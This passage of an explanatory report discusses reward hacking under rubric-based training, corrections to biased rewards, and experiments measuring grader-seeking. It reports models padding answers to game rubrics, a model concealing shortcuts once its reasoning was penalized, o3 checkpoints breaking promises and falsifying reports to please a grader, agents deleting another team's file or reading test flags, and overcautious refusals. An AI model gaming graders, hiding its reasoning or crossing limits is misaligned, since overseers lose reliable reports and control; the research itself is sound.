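| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Almost all of the improvement came from criteria that reward an answer for containing something, which carried most of the weight. The share of these criteria satisfied, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. For criteria that check for errors or unwanted content, the share fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which a model can add in one stock sentence. The share satisfied there rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. For specific medical facts, which the model has to know, it rose only from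 21.1% to 33.7%.

The multitask model of limited effort predicts losses like these. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational because they didn't train a model on a rubric that gave more weight to avoiding faults. The losses were smaller with a stronger verifier. In medicine, GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

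The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench questions. Excluding ties, the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 57% of comparisons, compared with 82% on the original prompts. The trained model's answers had also grown less on HealthBench, to 1.7 times their original length.

### What the reversal does not establish

Mahmoud and colleagues show that a rubric can reward answers that capable judges consider worse, but they didn't train any model on an overall score, so they don't show that a rubric is a worse reward than the alternatives. A model trained on an overall score might have become just as wordy, or learned to sound more confident. The baseline in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment suggests that an overall score from a weak judge can be a poor reward, at least when criteria determine the final grade.

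The judges without a rubric weren't entirely free to decide what mattered, either. They worked from written anchors for the five qualities and instructions to rank a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors. Padding could lower the scores for both conciseness and relevance. The factual correctness scale also penalized length, because it counted errors rather than the share of claims that were false. If 10% of the claims were false, an answer with ten claims would score about 5, while an answer with forty would score 3.

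In a sample of 200 prompts, answers that satisfied more of the criteria for including content contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. Much of the fall in factual correctness may therefore come from longer answers rather than less reliable claims. The additional false claims could still matter to a patient, who might act on any one of them.

The overall score, by contrast, had no definition. The judges' instructions were to combine the qualities "as you see fit", so nobody had decided how much completeness was worth relative to conciseness. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two language models compared answers from trained and untrained models without a rubric. In science, one preferred the untrained model 1% of the time and the other 90% of the time. When an overall judgment depends this much on the judge, a developer can't use it to determine whether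 training has improved the answers.

The rubrics came from RubricHub, a dataset of automatically generated criteria, and no one had systematized the goal before they were written. The definition of clinical usefulness developed earlier would penalize an answer for burying a relevant warning among generic ones, and would give weight to whether a patient could state the next step after one reading. A rubric derived from that definition would at least be designed to penalize the behavior that Mahmoud and colleagues observed. Experts don't automatically write balanced criteria, though. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics also lean heavily toward criteria for including content.

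*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives stronger evidence that the reversal in medicine is real. It repeated training with three random seeds, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues had one run per setting. It also judged answers by criteria that physicians had written and training hadn't used, so the measure was defined in advance. The 4-billion-parameter model went from satisfying 26.6% of the training-style criteria to 32.1%, but its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. In one case, the trained model did not tell the user to call 911 until more than 2,000 characters into its answer. A language model applied the physicians' criteria, so human judgment affected the scores only through how the criteria were worded.

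The cause is less clear. Mahmoud and colleagues blame missing criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the criteria word for word and changed only how it combined them. Requiring groups of criteria to be met together raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0% to 34.9%, and having the judge give one score for the whole list raised it to 36.7%. These changes recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss, so how the criteria are combined matters, but most of the loss remained. Both explanations could be right, since a rubric could omit a criterion about buried advice and also let an answer make up for failing hard criteria by meeting easy ones.

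The effect also varied by subject. On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the model trained on the rubric. Criteria for creative writing may be harder to satisfy by adding stock material, though the study does not establish the reason.

### The missing trial

To test whether defining the quality first reduces reward hacking, a developer would have to change only the definition. For the medical assistant, the developer could hire one pool of raters and divide it at random. Both groups would choose the better answer in each pair, but only one would have the written definition of clinical usefulness, with its weights and boundary cases.

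The cost of writing the definition should come out of the second group's budget. If each group has $10,000 and a rating costs 50 cents, the group without a definition can provide 20,000 ratings. If experts spend $3,000 on the definition and pilot answers, the group with a definition can provide only 14,000. The developer would then train the same kind of reward model on each set of ratings, and the same starting policy against each reward model, with several random seeds. To separate the effect of having a definition from the effect of scoring a list of criteria, a third group could spend its budget on turning the definition into a rubric for a verifier.

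The developer should compare the policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model and at several points in training. Otherwise, a reward could appear safer just because the policy learned more slowly from it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger KL penalty restored the score on the physicians' criteria only by keeping the policy close to the starting model.

Pharmacists who don't know which policy wrote each answer should then score the answers on the qualities in the definition and on those the developer recorded leaving out, such as the comfort an answer gives. Scoring only the qualities in the definition would favor the defined group and could miss the most important losses.

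People must also be free to disagree with the criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checked its automated judge by having two authors grade answers from 24 points in training. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. But they used the same rubrics as the judge, so the check shows only that the judge applied the rubrics much as people would, and it couldn't have revealed a quality that the rubrics left out.

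The hardest part is choosing the final measure. The defined group has an advantage if the pharmacists apply the definition, and the undefined group has one if they pick the answer they like. A fairer test would measure the developer's original aim more directly. Adults without medical training could each read one answer and say what they would do next, and pharmacists could then judge whether that choice was safe and effective. Neither reward is trained on these choices.

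The trial would need about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer one policy's answers 55% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. Differences between training runs would increase that number.

A policy in either group would be reward hacking if its own reward kept rising while its blinded assessments fell. If this happened less or later in the defined group, for both listed and unlisted qualities, that would be strong evidence that defining the goal first helps. If the defined group did better on the listed qualities but worse on the rest, the definition would mainly have changed which qualities training made worse.

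Of the experiments above, those by Gunjal and colleagues and by Viswanathan and colleagues come closest to this design. Each used the same judge with and without criteria and trained from the same starting model. But language models did the rating, and the main comparisons relied on benchmarks instead of blinded human assessment at matched KL divergence. Mahmoud and colleagues propose changing the weights of different kinds of criteria and adding criteria for specific faults. Those experiments would test their explanation of the losses, but showing whether written criteria reduce hacking would also require a group trained without criteria.

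## Correcting a reward after it has been gamed

Suppose pharmacists check a trained medical assistant and find that its answers have tripled in length, with the signs of bleeding buried near the end. The obvious correction, subtracting points for length and training again, will probably shorten the answers. It may also affect qualities the developer did not mean to change, because length is correlated with many other features of an answer.

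Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study this side effect in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They use the term for cases where a correction aimed at one irrelevant feature shifts the policy along another, while true reward stays the same or falls.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, against an open reward model for 600 steps. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and ran each version with four random seeds. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, where a model writes an answer and gives a probability that the answer is right.

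| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the correction worked.

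The overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues describe came mostly from lower accuracy, while the model's stated confidence barely changed. The gap between the two grew from 24 points to 43, and lower accuracy accounted for 15 of those 19 extra points. Confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer carried higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%.

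They suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which adds words and already tends to score badly with reward models. They didn't test whether the trained policy's reward depended more on confidence, and they didn't count refusals. A model trained to be brief might also recall less before it answers, which would lower accuracy even if confidence played no part. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy under the larger penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

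The side effect may differ between setups. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to three other models, with a different reward model. The remaining fault was overcautious refusal, but nobody compared how often it occurred with and without the penalty.

### How one penalty moves several qualities

The Gaussian formula for optimal training with a KL penalty, $Sg/\beta$, shows how this can happen. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose length, expressed confidence and accuracy each have a standard deviation of 1 among the starting model's answers. Length has a correlation of −0.3 with confidence and +0.2 with accuracy, while confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. The developer adds a penalty of 1 on length, with $\beta = 0.5$. The averages then move by

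$$\text{length: } \frac{-1}{0.5} = -2, \qquad \text{confidence: } \frac{(-0.3)(-1)}{0.5} = +0.6, \qquad \text{accuracy: } \frac{(0.2)(-1)}{0.5} = -0.4.$$

Confidence rises because this model's shorter answers tend to be its more confident ones.

The developer could penalize confidence as well. Penalties of 1.10 on length and 0.33 on confidence would shorten answers by the same 2 standard deviations and leave confidence unchanged. Accuracy would then fall by 0.44 instead of 0.40, because the length penalty would have to be larger. Correcting a second feature protects it, but can slightly worsen one that the developer isn't watching.

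In this example, accuracy falls only because it is correlated with length, and it would fall just as far if confidence hadn't changed. So when a correction raises confidence and lowers accuracy, the rise in confidence may not have caused the loss.

Correlations like these exist in real answers. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favor endorsement. In their training experiment, however, they found no clear change in a different form of sycophancy, in which the model abandons a correct answer when the user questions it.

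### Five outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies trained from the same starting model, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They consider the change in true reward and whether any irrelevant feature other than the targeted one has shifted. The invented example above gives four of their outcomes if accuracy is the true reward and only the starting model's correlations vary:

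| Starting model | Length–confidence correlation | Length–accuracy correlation | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 | Success |
| B | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.4 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | Overcorrection |

If neither confidence nor true reward changes, the correction had no effect that matters. If confidence shifts and true reward stays the same, the substitution is called neutral. The outcome can also depend on the answers used to estimate how much the reward favors length, because a correction fitted to human-rated answers may differ from one fitted to answers rated by a language model.

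One weakness of the classification is that it counts a shift in either direction. In one of their simulated cases, the original reward favored two irrelevant features that were positively correlated. Removing the first bias made the policy exploit the second less, and true reward fell because the first feature was also correlated with quality. They still label this harmful substitution, although neither bias replaced the other. A developer should therefore report the direction of each shift as well as its size.

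The classification also depends on which features someone has decided are irrelevant. Lamparth and colleagues treat confidence as irrelevant to factual accuracy. But the medical assistant should sound certain when it says "call an ambulance now" and keep the hedge in "this is usually safe." The developer needs to define how confidence should relate to the evidence before counting a rise in average confidence as a fault.

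### Why a fixed test set cannot certify the correction

The four starting models in the table also illustrate the idea of the proof. If a developer tests the corrected reward on a fixed set of answers written by other models, each answer has the same original score, corrected score and true reward whether the developer then trains model A, B, C or D. Any statistic computed from these scores, including ranking accuracy and the remaining correlation with length, is therefore also the same in all four cases. Yet training succeeds with model A and does harm with C and D, so the developer cannot use any such statistic to predict the outcome, even if the true reward of every answer in the set is known.

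More criteria or more categories of question wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't apply if the test answers are the starting model's own. The developer could then in principle predict the result of training by reweighting those answers. But if training moves the policy 10 nats of KL divergence from the starting model, the answers the trained policy favors are so rare among the starting model's outputs that a reliable prediction could require on the order of $e^{10}$, or 22,000, samples per prompt. Someone would also have to judge the quality of those samples.

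Fixed tests are still useful for choosing between rewards. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, who trained policies against ten reward models of varying quality. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, one such test, had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the policies' performance after reinforcement learning. This correlation is strong enough to rule out the worst reward models, but not to confirm that a particular correction worked.

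Ranking accuracy also misses changes in scale. If a correction halves every gap between scores, the rankings stay the same, but training behaves as if the developer had doubled the KL penalty. The new policy might then look less prone to hacking only because it has learned less. The developer can catch this by comparing the spread of scores before and after the correction.

### What 30 published corrections measured

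Lamparth and colleagues prove that a different test is sufficient. The developer trains one policy on each version of the reward, then measures true reward and every listed irrelevant feature on the two policies' own outputs. The test is sufficient almost by definition, because it measures the quantities that define the outcomes. If it finds no problem, that result covers only the listed features. Because the test compares averages, it can also miss a change that makes some answers much better and others much worse. Lamparth and colleagues suggest a version that takes less compute, which uses best-of-$n$ sampling or a short training run and lists at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

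Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to establish a clean success. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes only from their own retests. Another 12 improved some measure of the resulting policy's output quality, but the studies didn't track a stated list of other features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, one of these 12, did track refusals of harmless requests, which were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common than under the uncorrected reward. The studies of the remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality. For example, ArmoRM's developers subtracted verbosity from its scores but didn't train a policy on the result.

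The survey shows that researchers rarely look for substitution, not that it is common. Most of the 12 may well be real successes.

Correcting a reward for length can easily remove something useful. Singhal and colleagues balanced their training data so that preferred answers were no longer than rejected ones on average. On one dataset, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%. ODIN, a 2024 method, trains a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one that doesn't, and discards the one that tracks length. Its developers found that it produced better answers at the same length, but a later reimplementation on other data showed no advantage.

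Lamparth and colleagues retested post-hoc reward calibration, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025. The method estimates how scores rise with length across a large set of answers and subtracts that trend. This can penalize longer answers even when the original reward had no length bias among answers to the same question. Suppose answers about drug interactions average 300 words and score 5, while answers about sprains average 100 words and score 3, but length doesn't affect the score within either topic. The method would subtract about 1 point per 100 words. Adding a 50-word warning about bleeding would therefore lower an answer's score by half a point.

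The retest, which used five reward models, had a similar result. Across all answers to a set of general prompts, calibration cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among 64 answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison best-of-$n$ sampling makes, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Answers chosen by the calibrated models won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons with those chosen by the original models. So calibration improved the measure it was designed to improve but made little difference to quality, except that one reward model's choices on math problems became less accurate (67.9%, down from 71.5%).

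A second method did better. It compares long and short answers to the same prompt, finds the direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates them, and removes it. Four of the five corrected reward models won between 51.5% and 54.4% of comparisons, but the fifth won only 46.2%. *Reward Bias Substitution* has five authors, three of whom had also developed this method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

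### Repairs for rubrics

A policy can game a rubric because the definition omits a fault, the verifier wrongly gives credit, the aggregation lets high scores on easy criteria offset low scores on hard ones, or training runs too long. Most published remedies address one of these causes at a time.

The simplest repair to the definition is to add criteria for known faults. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) does this during training. A language model compares answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy and writes new criteria based on the differences. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. The method suits faults that appear only under optimization, which no one could have found in pilot answers. But the language model has to identify a difference as a fault. If it is biased toward a confident tone, it may write a criterion that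 rewards one.

A stronger verifier gives less undeserved credit, as in the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, but it can't penalize a fault that the rubric leaves out. It is also expensive. In *Rubric Dropout*, the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the one used for training, so the researchers used it only for periodic checks.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes changing how criteria are aggregated, using protocol-level rubrics. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five phases, such as ruling out an emergency, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go next. It then rewrites each phase as a single description that ends with a failure to avoid, such as delaying urgent care. An answer earns all of a phase's credit or none, and it earns none if it commits the failure. The reward still adds up the weights of the phases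 that earn credit.

The table compares this with other changes to the same 4-billion-parameter model's training. Each trained result is an average of three runs.

| Training | Score on training-style criteria | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
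| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Protocol-level rubrics without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely helped, since length was only the most visible symptom of the fault. Changing the weights didn't help either.

Protocol-level rubrics recovered 38% of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The untrained model still did much better on those criteria, and the trained model's answers were still more than three times as long, because a policy can make up for missed credit in one phase by earning it in another. Asking the judge for one score on the whole list worked equally well here and is simpler. But in science, protocol-level rubrics recovered 7.5 points, while the methods that kept the criteria separate or preserved their exact wording recovered at most 3.2.

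This remedy changes more than the aggregation, because its failure clauses cover faults that the original criteria didn't mention. Before any training, when the researchers edited answers to recommend an unnecessary high-risk test, the ordinary rubric's reward rose by 0.3 points, while the protocol-level reward fell by 5.8. The clauses may also have improved the trained model, but the 2.3-point difference in the table is within the variation between runs.

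Another option is to skip reinforcement learning. Training the same model to imitate example answers from the rubric dataset raised its score on the physicians' criteria to 66.3, above the untrained model's score. The examples may have been better than anything the small model could write itself. Imitation hurt performance elsewhere, including a 12-point drop on a graduate-level science test for the 8-billion-parameter model.

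*Rubric Dropout* keeps the rubric unchanged but ignores a random share of its criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Suppose one answer leads the average by 6 points because of one heavily weighted criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both lead by 3 points on average, but the first answer's lead has a standard deviation of 3 and the second's only 1.2. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from answers that are better on many criteria. The paper offers this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

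The researchers trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, and a stronger judge graded them on other benchmarks every 20 steps. For the largest model in science, the judge's score peaked at 67.5% and averaged 50.4% late in training with no criteria dropped. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8% and averaged 57.4%. In medicine, the late average was 28.2% without dropping criteria and 30.1% with it. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Each setting had only one run, but dropping some share of the criteria helped at every model size in both subjects.

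Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The science model without dropout scored 10 points higher at its peak than the model with dropout did later in training. A developer who can use a stronger judge should stop training near the peak, with or without dropout.

Rubrics often contain several criteria that reward the same thing, which weakens the method. If three criteria all reward a tidy summary, dropping each with a 50% chance removes all three only one time in eight. The paper's second version of the method, Block Dropout, groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which improved the stronger judge's scores further. A different method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best distinguish the sampled answers, averaged 27.0% in medicine, worse than no remedy. The paper suggests that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning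 to game.

These remedies leave different things unmeasured:

| Part repaired | Remedy | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | New criteria written during training | Faults that the model writing the criteria doesn't notice or happens to like |
| Verifier | A stronger judge | Anything the rubric omits |
| Aggregation | Protocol-level rubrics | Padding that no failure clause covers, and trade-offs between phases |
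| Training | Rubric Dropout | Anything the full rubric omits, since every subset omits it too |

Only the first of these is designed to find a missing quality. For the others, the developer has to know what is missing already.

### Penalizing a sign of the behavior

Some corrections target evidence of a fault instead of the fault itself. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

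A developer who counted only the mentions would have thought that shortcuts had become much rarer. The penalty had made the mentions a worse measure of the behavior, because it applied only to shortcuts the model mentioned. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

The medical assistant could have the same problem with false claims of certainty. If the developer penalizes the phrase "completely safe", the assistant might start giving the proper caveats, or it might write "no cause for concern" instead. Pharmacists can tell which has happened by checking whether the answers match the evidence, but only if the penalty doesn't depend on the same check. A developer who has a reliable sign of a fault may do better to keep it for monitoring than to train against it.

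### An order of work after finding a hack

Take the assistant whose answers have tripled in length. The developer should begin by finding out which part of the process favors the padding, using pairs of answers that differ only in that respect:

1. If pharmacists applying the definition also prefer the padded answer, the definition is at fault.
2. If they prefer the concise answer but ordinary raters don't, the problem is in the ratings.
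3. If the verifier credits the padded answer with criteria it doesn't meet, the verifier needs replacing or the criteria need clearer wording.
4. If every verdict is right but the total still favors the padded answer, the rubric is missing a fault or combines the criteria badly.

If the reward ranks all these pairs correctly, the developer should look at answers from successive points in training. The policy may have begun to produce kinds of answers that the reward scores wrongly. Stopping training earlier could be enough until the developer has collected judgments on such answers.

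The next step is to correct the definition before changing any weights. A rule that shorter answers are better would penalize a necessary warning as much as a paragraph of filler. The definition of clinical usefulness already treats burying the relevant warning among generic ones as a fault, so the rubric should include that fault, with examples. Changing the weights makes sense when the definition is right and the reward departs from it. Both attempts described above to reweight rubrics failed, though neither started from a revised definition.

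Before retraining, the developer should test the corrected reward on new pairs of answers, including some where a long answer is necessary, such as one for a patient who takes five medicines. A reward that passes may still be flawed, but catching one that fails would avoid a wasted training run.

Retraining should start from the original model, not the one that learned the hack, so that the developer can separate the effects of the new reward from behavior learned under the old one. Testing the correction at partial strength also helps. If it improves true reward at half strength but lowers it at full strength, the full correction was too strong. If it lowers true reward at every strength, it is probably removing something useful. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend repeating the comparison with a second starting model from a different family, because the same correction can succeed with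 one model and fail with another.

Finally, people should judge new answers from both policies without knowing which policy wrote each one. They should score the answers on every part of the definition and on everything the developer recorded leaving out of it. That record is useful because it lists qualities the correction might disturb and was written before anyone knew what the correction would be. The developer should add confidence, sycophancy and refusals to the qualities being scored if they aren't already included.

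Pharmacists would need to read about 430 answers from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false reassurance from 5% of answers to 10%. If they check ten independent qualities at the usual 5% significance level, there is also a 40% chance that at least one appears to change when none has. A second training run with a different seed can show whether an apparent change is real. If it is, the developer should add it to the definition as a fault and repeat the same steps.

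## Telling a model that pursues the task from one that pursues the grade

The corrected medical assistant could still be reward-seeking even if it passes every check: pharmacists like its answers, its answers mention the signs of bleeding early, and none of the qualities the developer recorded has become worse. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader gives the same answers as one that has learned to help patients.

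### Why training doesn't separate them

Suppose the grader rewards the intended answer on 98% of training prompts and some other answer on the remaining 2%. A model that always gives the intended answer earns the reward 98% of the time, while a model that always gives the rewarded answer earns it every time. Training therefore favors the model that pursues the grade. A more accurate grader shrinks this advantage, but even with a perfect grader the two models would only earn the same reward. The model that pursues the task earns more only if the other model misjudges what the grader rewards. If the other model guesses wrong on 5% of prompts, it earns the reward only 95% of the time. Such mistakes should become rarer as models get better at recognizing how developers train them.

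Editing answers could separate warnings from headings in the comparison data, but adding new training prompts is less useful for telling a model that pursues the task from one that pursues the grade. If the grader also rewards the intended answer on the new prompts, a reward-seeking model has an incentive to give that answer too.

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals what it is pursuing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, describes a case where a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and it answered 4.

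But models don't always write down such reasoning. The researchers' full paper reports tests designed to bring out reward-seeking in two checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training) of OpenAI's o3 model. The checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least 7% of each checkpoint's transcripts contain such an action but no writing about graders. Penalizing the reasoning could widen the gap between the two rates, as Google's accident with Gemini 4 Argon suggests.

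### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measures reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behavior changes. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may suspect a test. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated a stated conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

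The researchers instead trained models on sets of about 4,600 invented articles, memos and papers, all written as though some claim about the grader were true. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models responded, because a model might simply have imitated that response.

Instilling one belief at a time didn't show which goal a model was pursuing, because the model could infer other beliefs from it. Suppose a model learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and starts using them. It may be pursuing the reward, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law and started using comprehensions.

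Højmark and colleagues therefore gave each model two conflicting preferences. One copy learned that the grader $G$ rewards a feature $f$ while another party $D$, such as the developer, wants the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is the share of outputs with the feature, the grader gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

For the medical assistant, $f$ could be listing the signs of bleeding. One copy would learn that the grader rewards listing them while the developer wants them left out, and the other would learn the opposite. The gap would be +100 percentage points for an assistant that always followed the grader and −100 for one that always followed the developer. A gap of zero could mean that the grader and the developer influence the assistant equally or that neither influences it.

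To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, every gap favored the party the version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to its training, which moved the model towards users but not far enough to offset the original model's lean towards the grader. This is plausible, but it means that a change in the gap is more reliable than its sign.

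They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to hack rewards. When the feature was list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that Kimi K2.5 learned the hacking less thoroughly.

### What happened as o3 trained

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to make o3 more capable. They began with three coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions.

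Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap grew during training for every pair that included the grader but changed comparatively little for the other pairs. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but less consistent on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma.

The flat gaps between the other parties could also mean that later checkpoints just learn more from the documents, which would magnify the grader gap they already had and leave near-zero gaps near zero. The researchers examined this separately, along with the effect of longer reasoning, and found that neither adequately explained the trend.

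They then tested honesty. In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish its coding assignment without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
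| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. In one transcript the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its grader would probably check whether the code passed its tests. It made the promise and broke it. On a second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

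The documents don't seem to have taught the late checkpoint to lie. It broke the promise about as often before reading any of them as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task. Most of the gap comes from the other copy, which became far more honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty. The 9% figure isn't evidence of good values, though, because that copy had also learned that its supposed developer's leadership wanted the task finished, and it kept its promise against their wishes.

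### Limits of the o3 experiment

The checkpoints had no safety training, so these figures don't describe the finished o3. Safety training might have weakened the tendency to side with the grader, or it might have taught the model that graders reward honesty, which would improve its behavior without changing what it pursues. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. But the original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for public use, already had a 33-point gap on list comprehensions, so finished models can show the tendency too.

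The honesty test also compared the grader with only one other party, the leadership. Suppose the grader's preference shifts the log-odds of breaking the promise by $a$, and the leadership's preference shifts them by $b$. The gap in log-odds is then $2(a-b)$. It rose from about 0.7 to 4.2 between the two checkpoints, which could mean that the grader gained influence, the leadership lost it, or both. The style experiments give some reason to think the grader gained influence, because its gap with each of the three other parties grew while those three stayed roughly level with one another.

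These tests were also limited to coding and similar agent tasks. Højmark and colleagues expect that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most sensitive to rewards in conversation, but they didn't test one. The result therefore shows that reinforcement learning can make a model follow its grader more closely, but it doesn't show how far RLHF would do so in a medical assistant. Models also sometimes failed to recall the implanted facts during a task, and the researchers couldn't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents favored one party.

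### What cheating rates count

Developers more often measure how frequently a model cheats. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

Gray Swan counts three kinds of behavior as cheating, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026): tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't cross. In one case, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This counts as cheating whether or not the agent had a grader in mind.

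Very different patterns of cheating can also produce the same average. A model that cheats every time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has a rate of 4%, and so does a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. The developer of the first model could fix that one scenario or avoid using the model for that kind of work, but neither would help if cheating could happen in any scenario.

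*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined whether passing scores were genuine. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. Some models searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the files that ran the test. Under the basic prompt, the models passed 41.5% of their attempts but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Passes obtained by cheating therefore made up 37.1% of all passes but only 15.4% of all attempts. Another measure, which Kouremetis calls cheat propensity, started at 33.0%, so a report on the experiment could cite any of three figures for cheating.

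Kouremetis compares the 37.1% with two earlier audits, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, and concludes that the problem is an order of magnitude worse. The 3.4% is the fairer comparison, because it and the 37.1% are both shares of successful runs. The 0.3% is a share of all logs, so it is better compared with the 15.4%. The audits may also have covered different models, so the difference in rates doesn't show how much cheating they missed.

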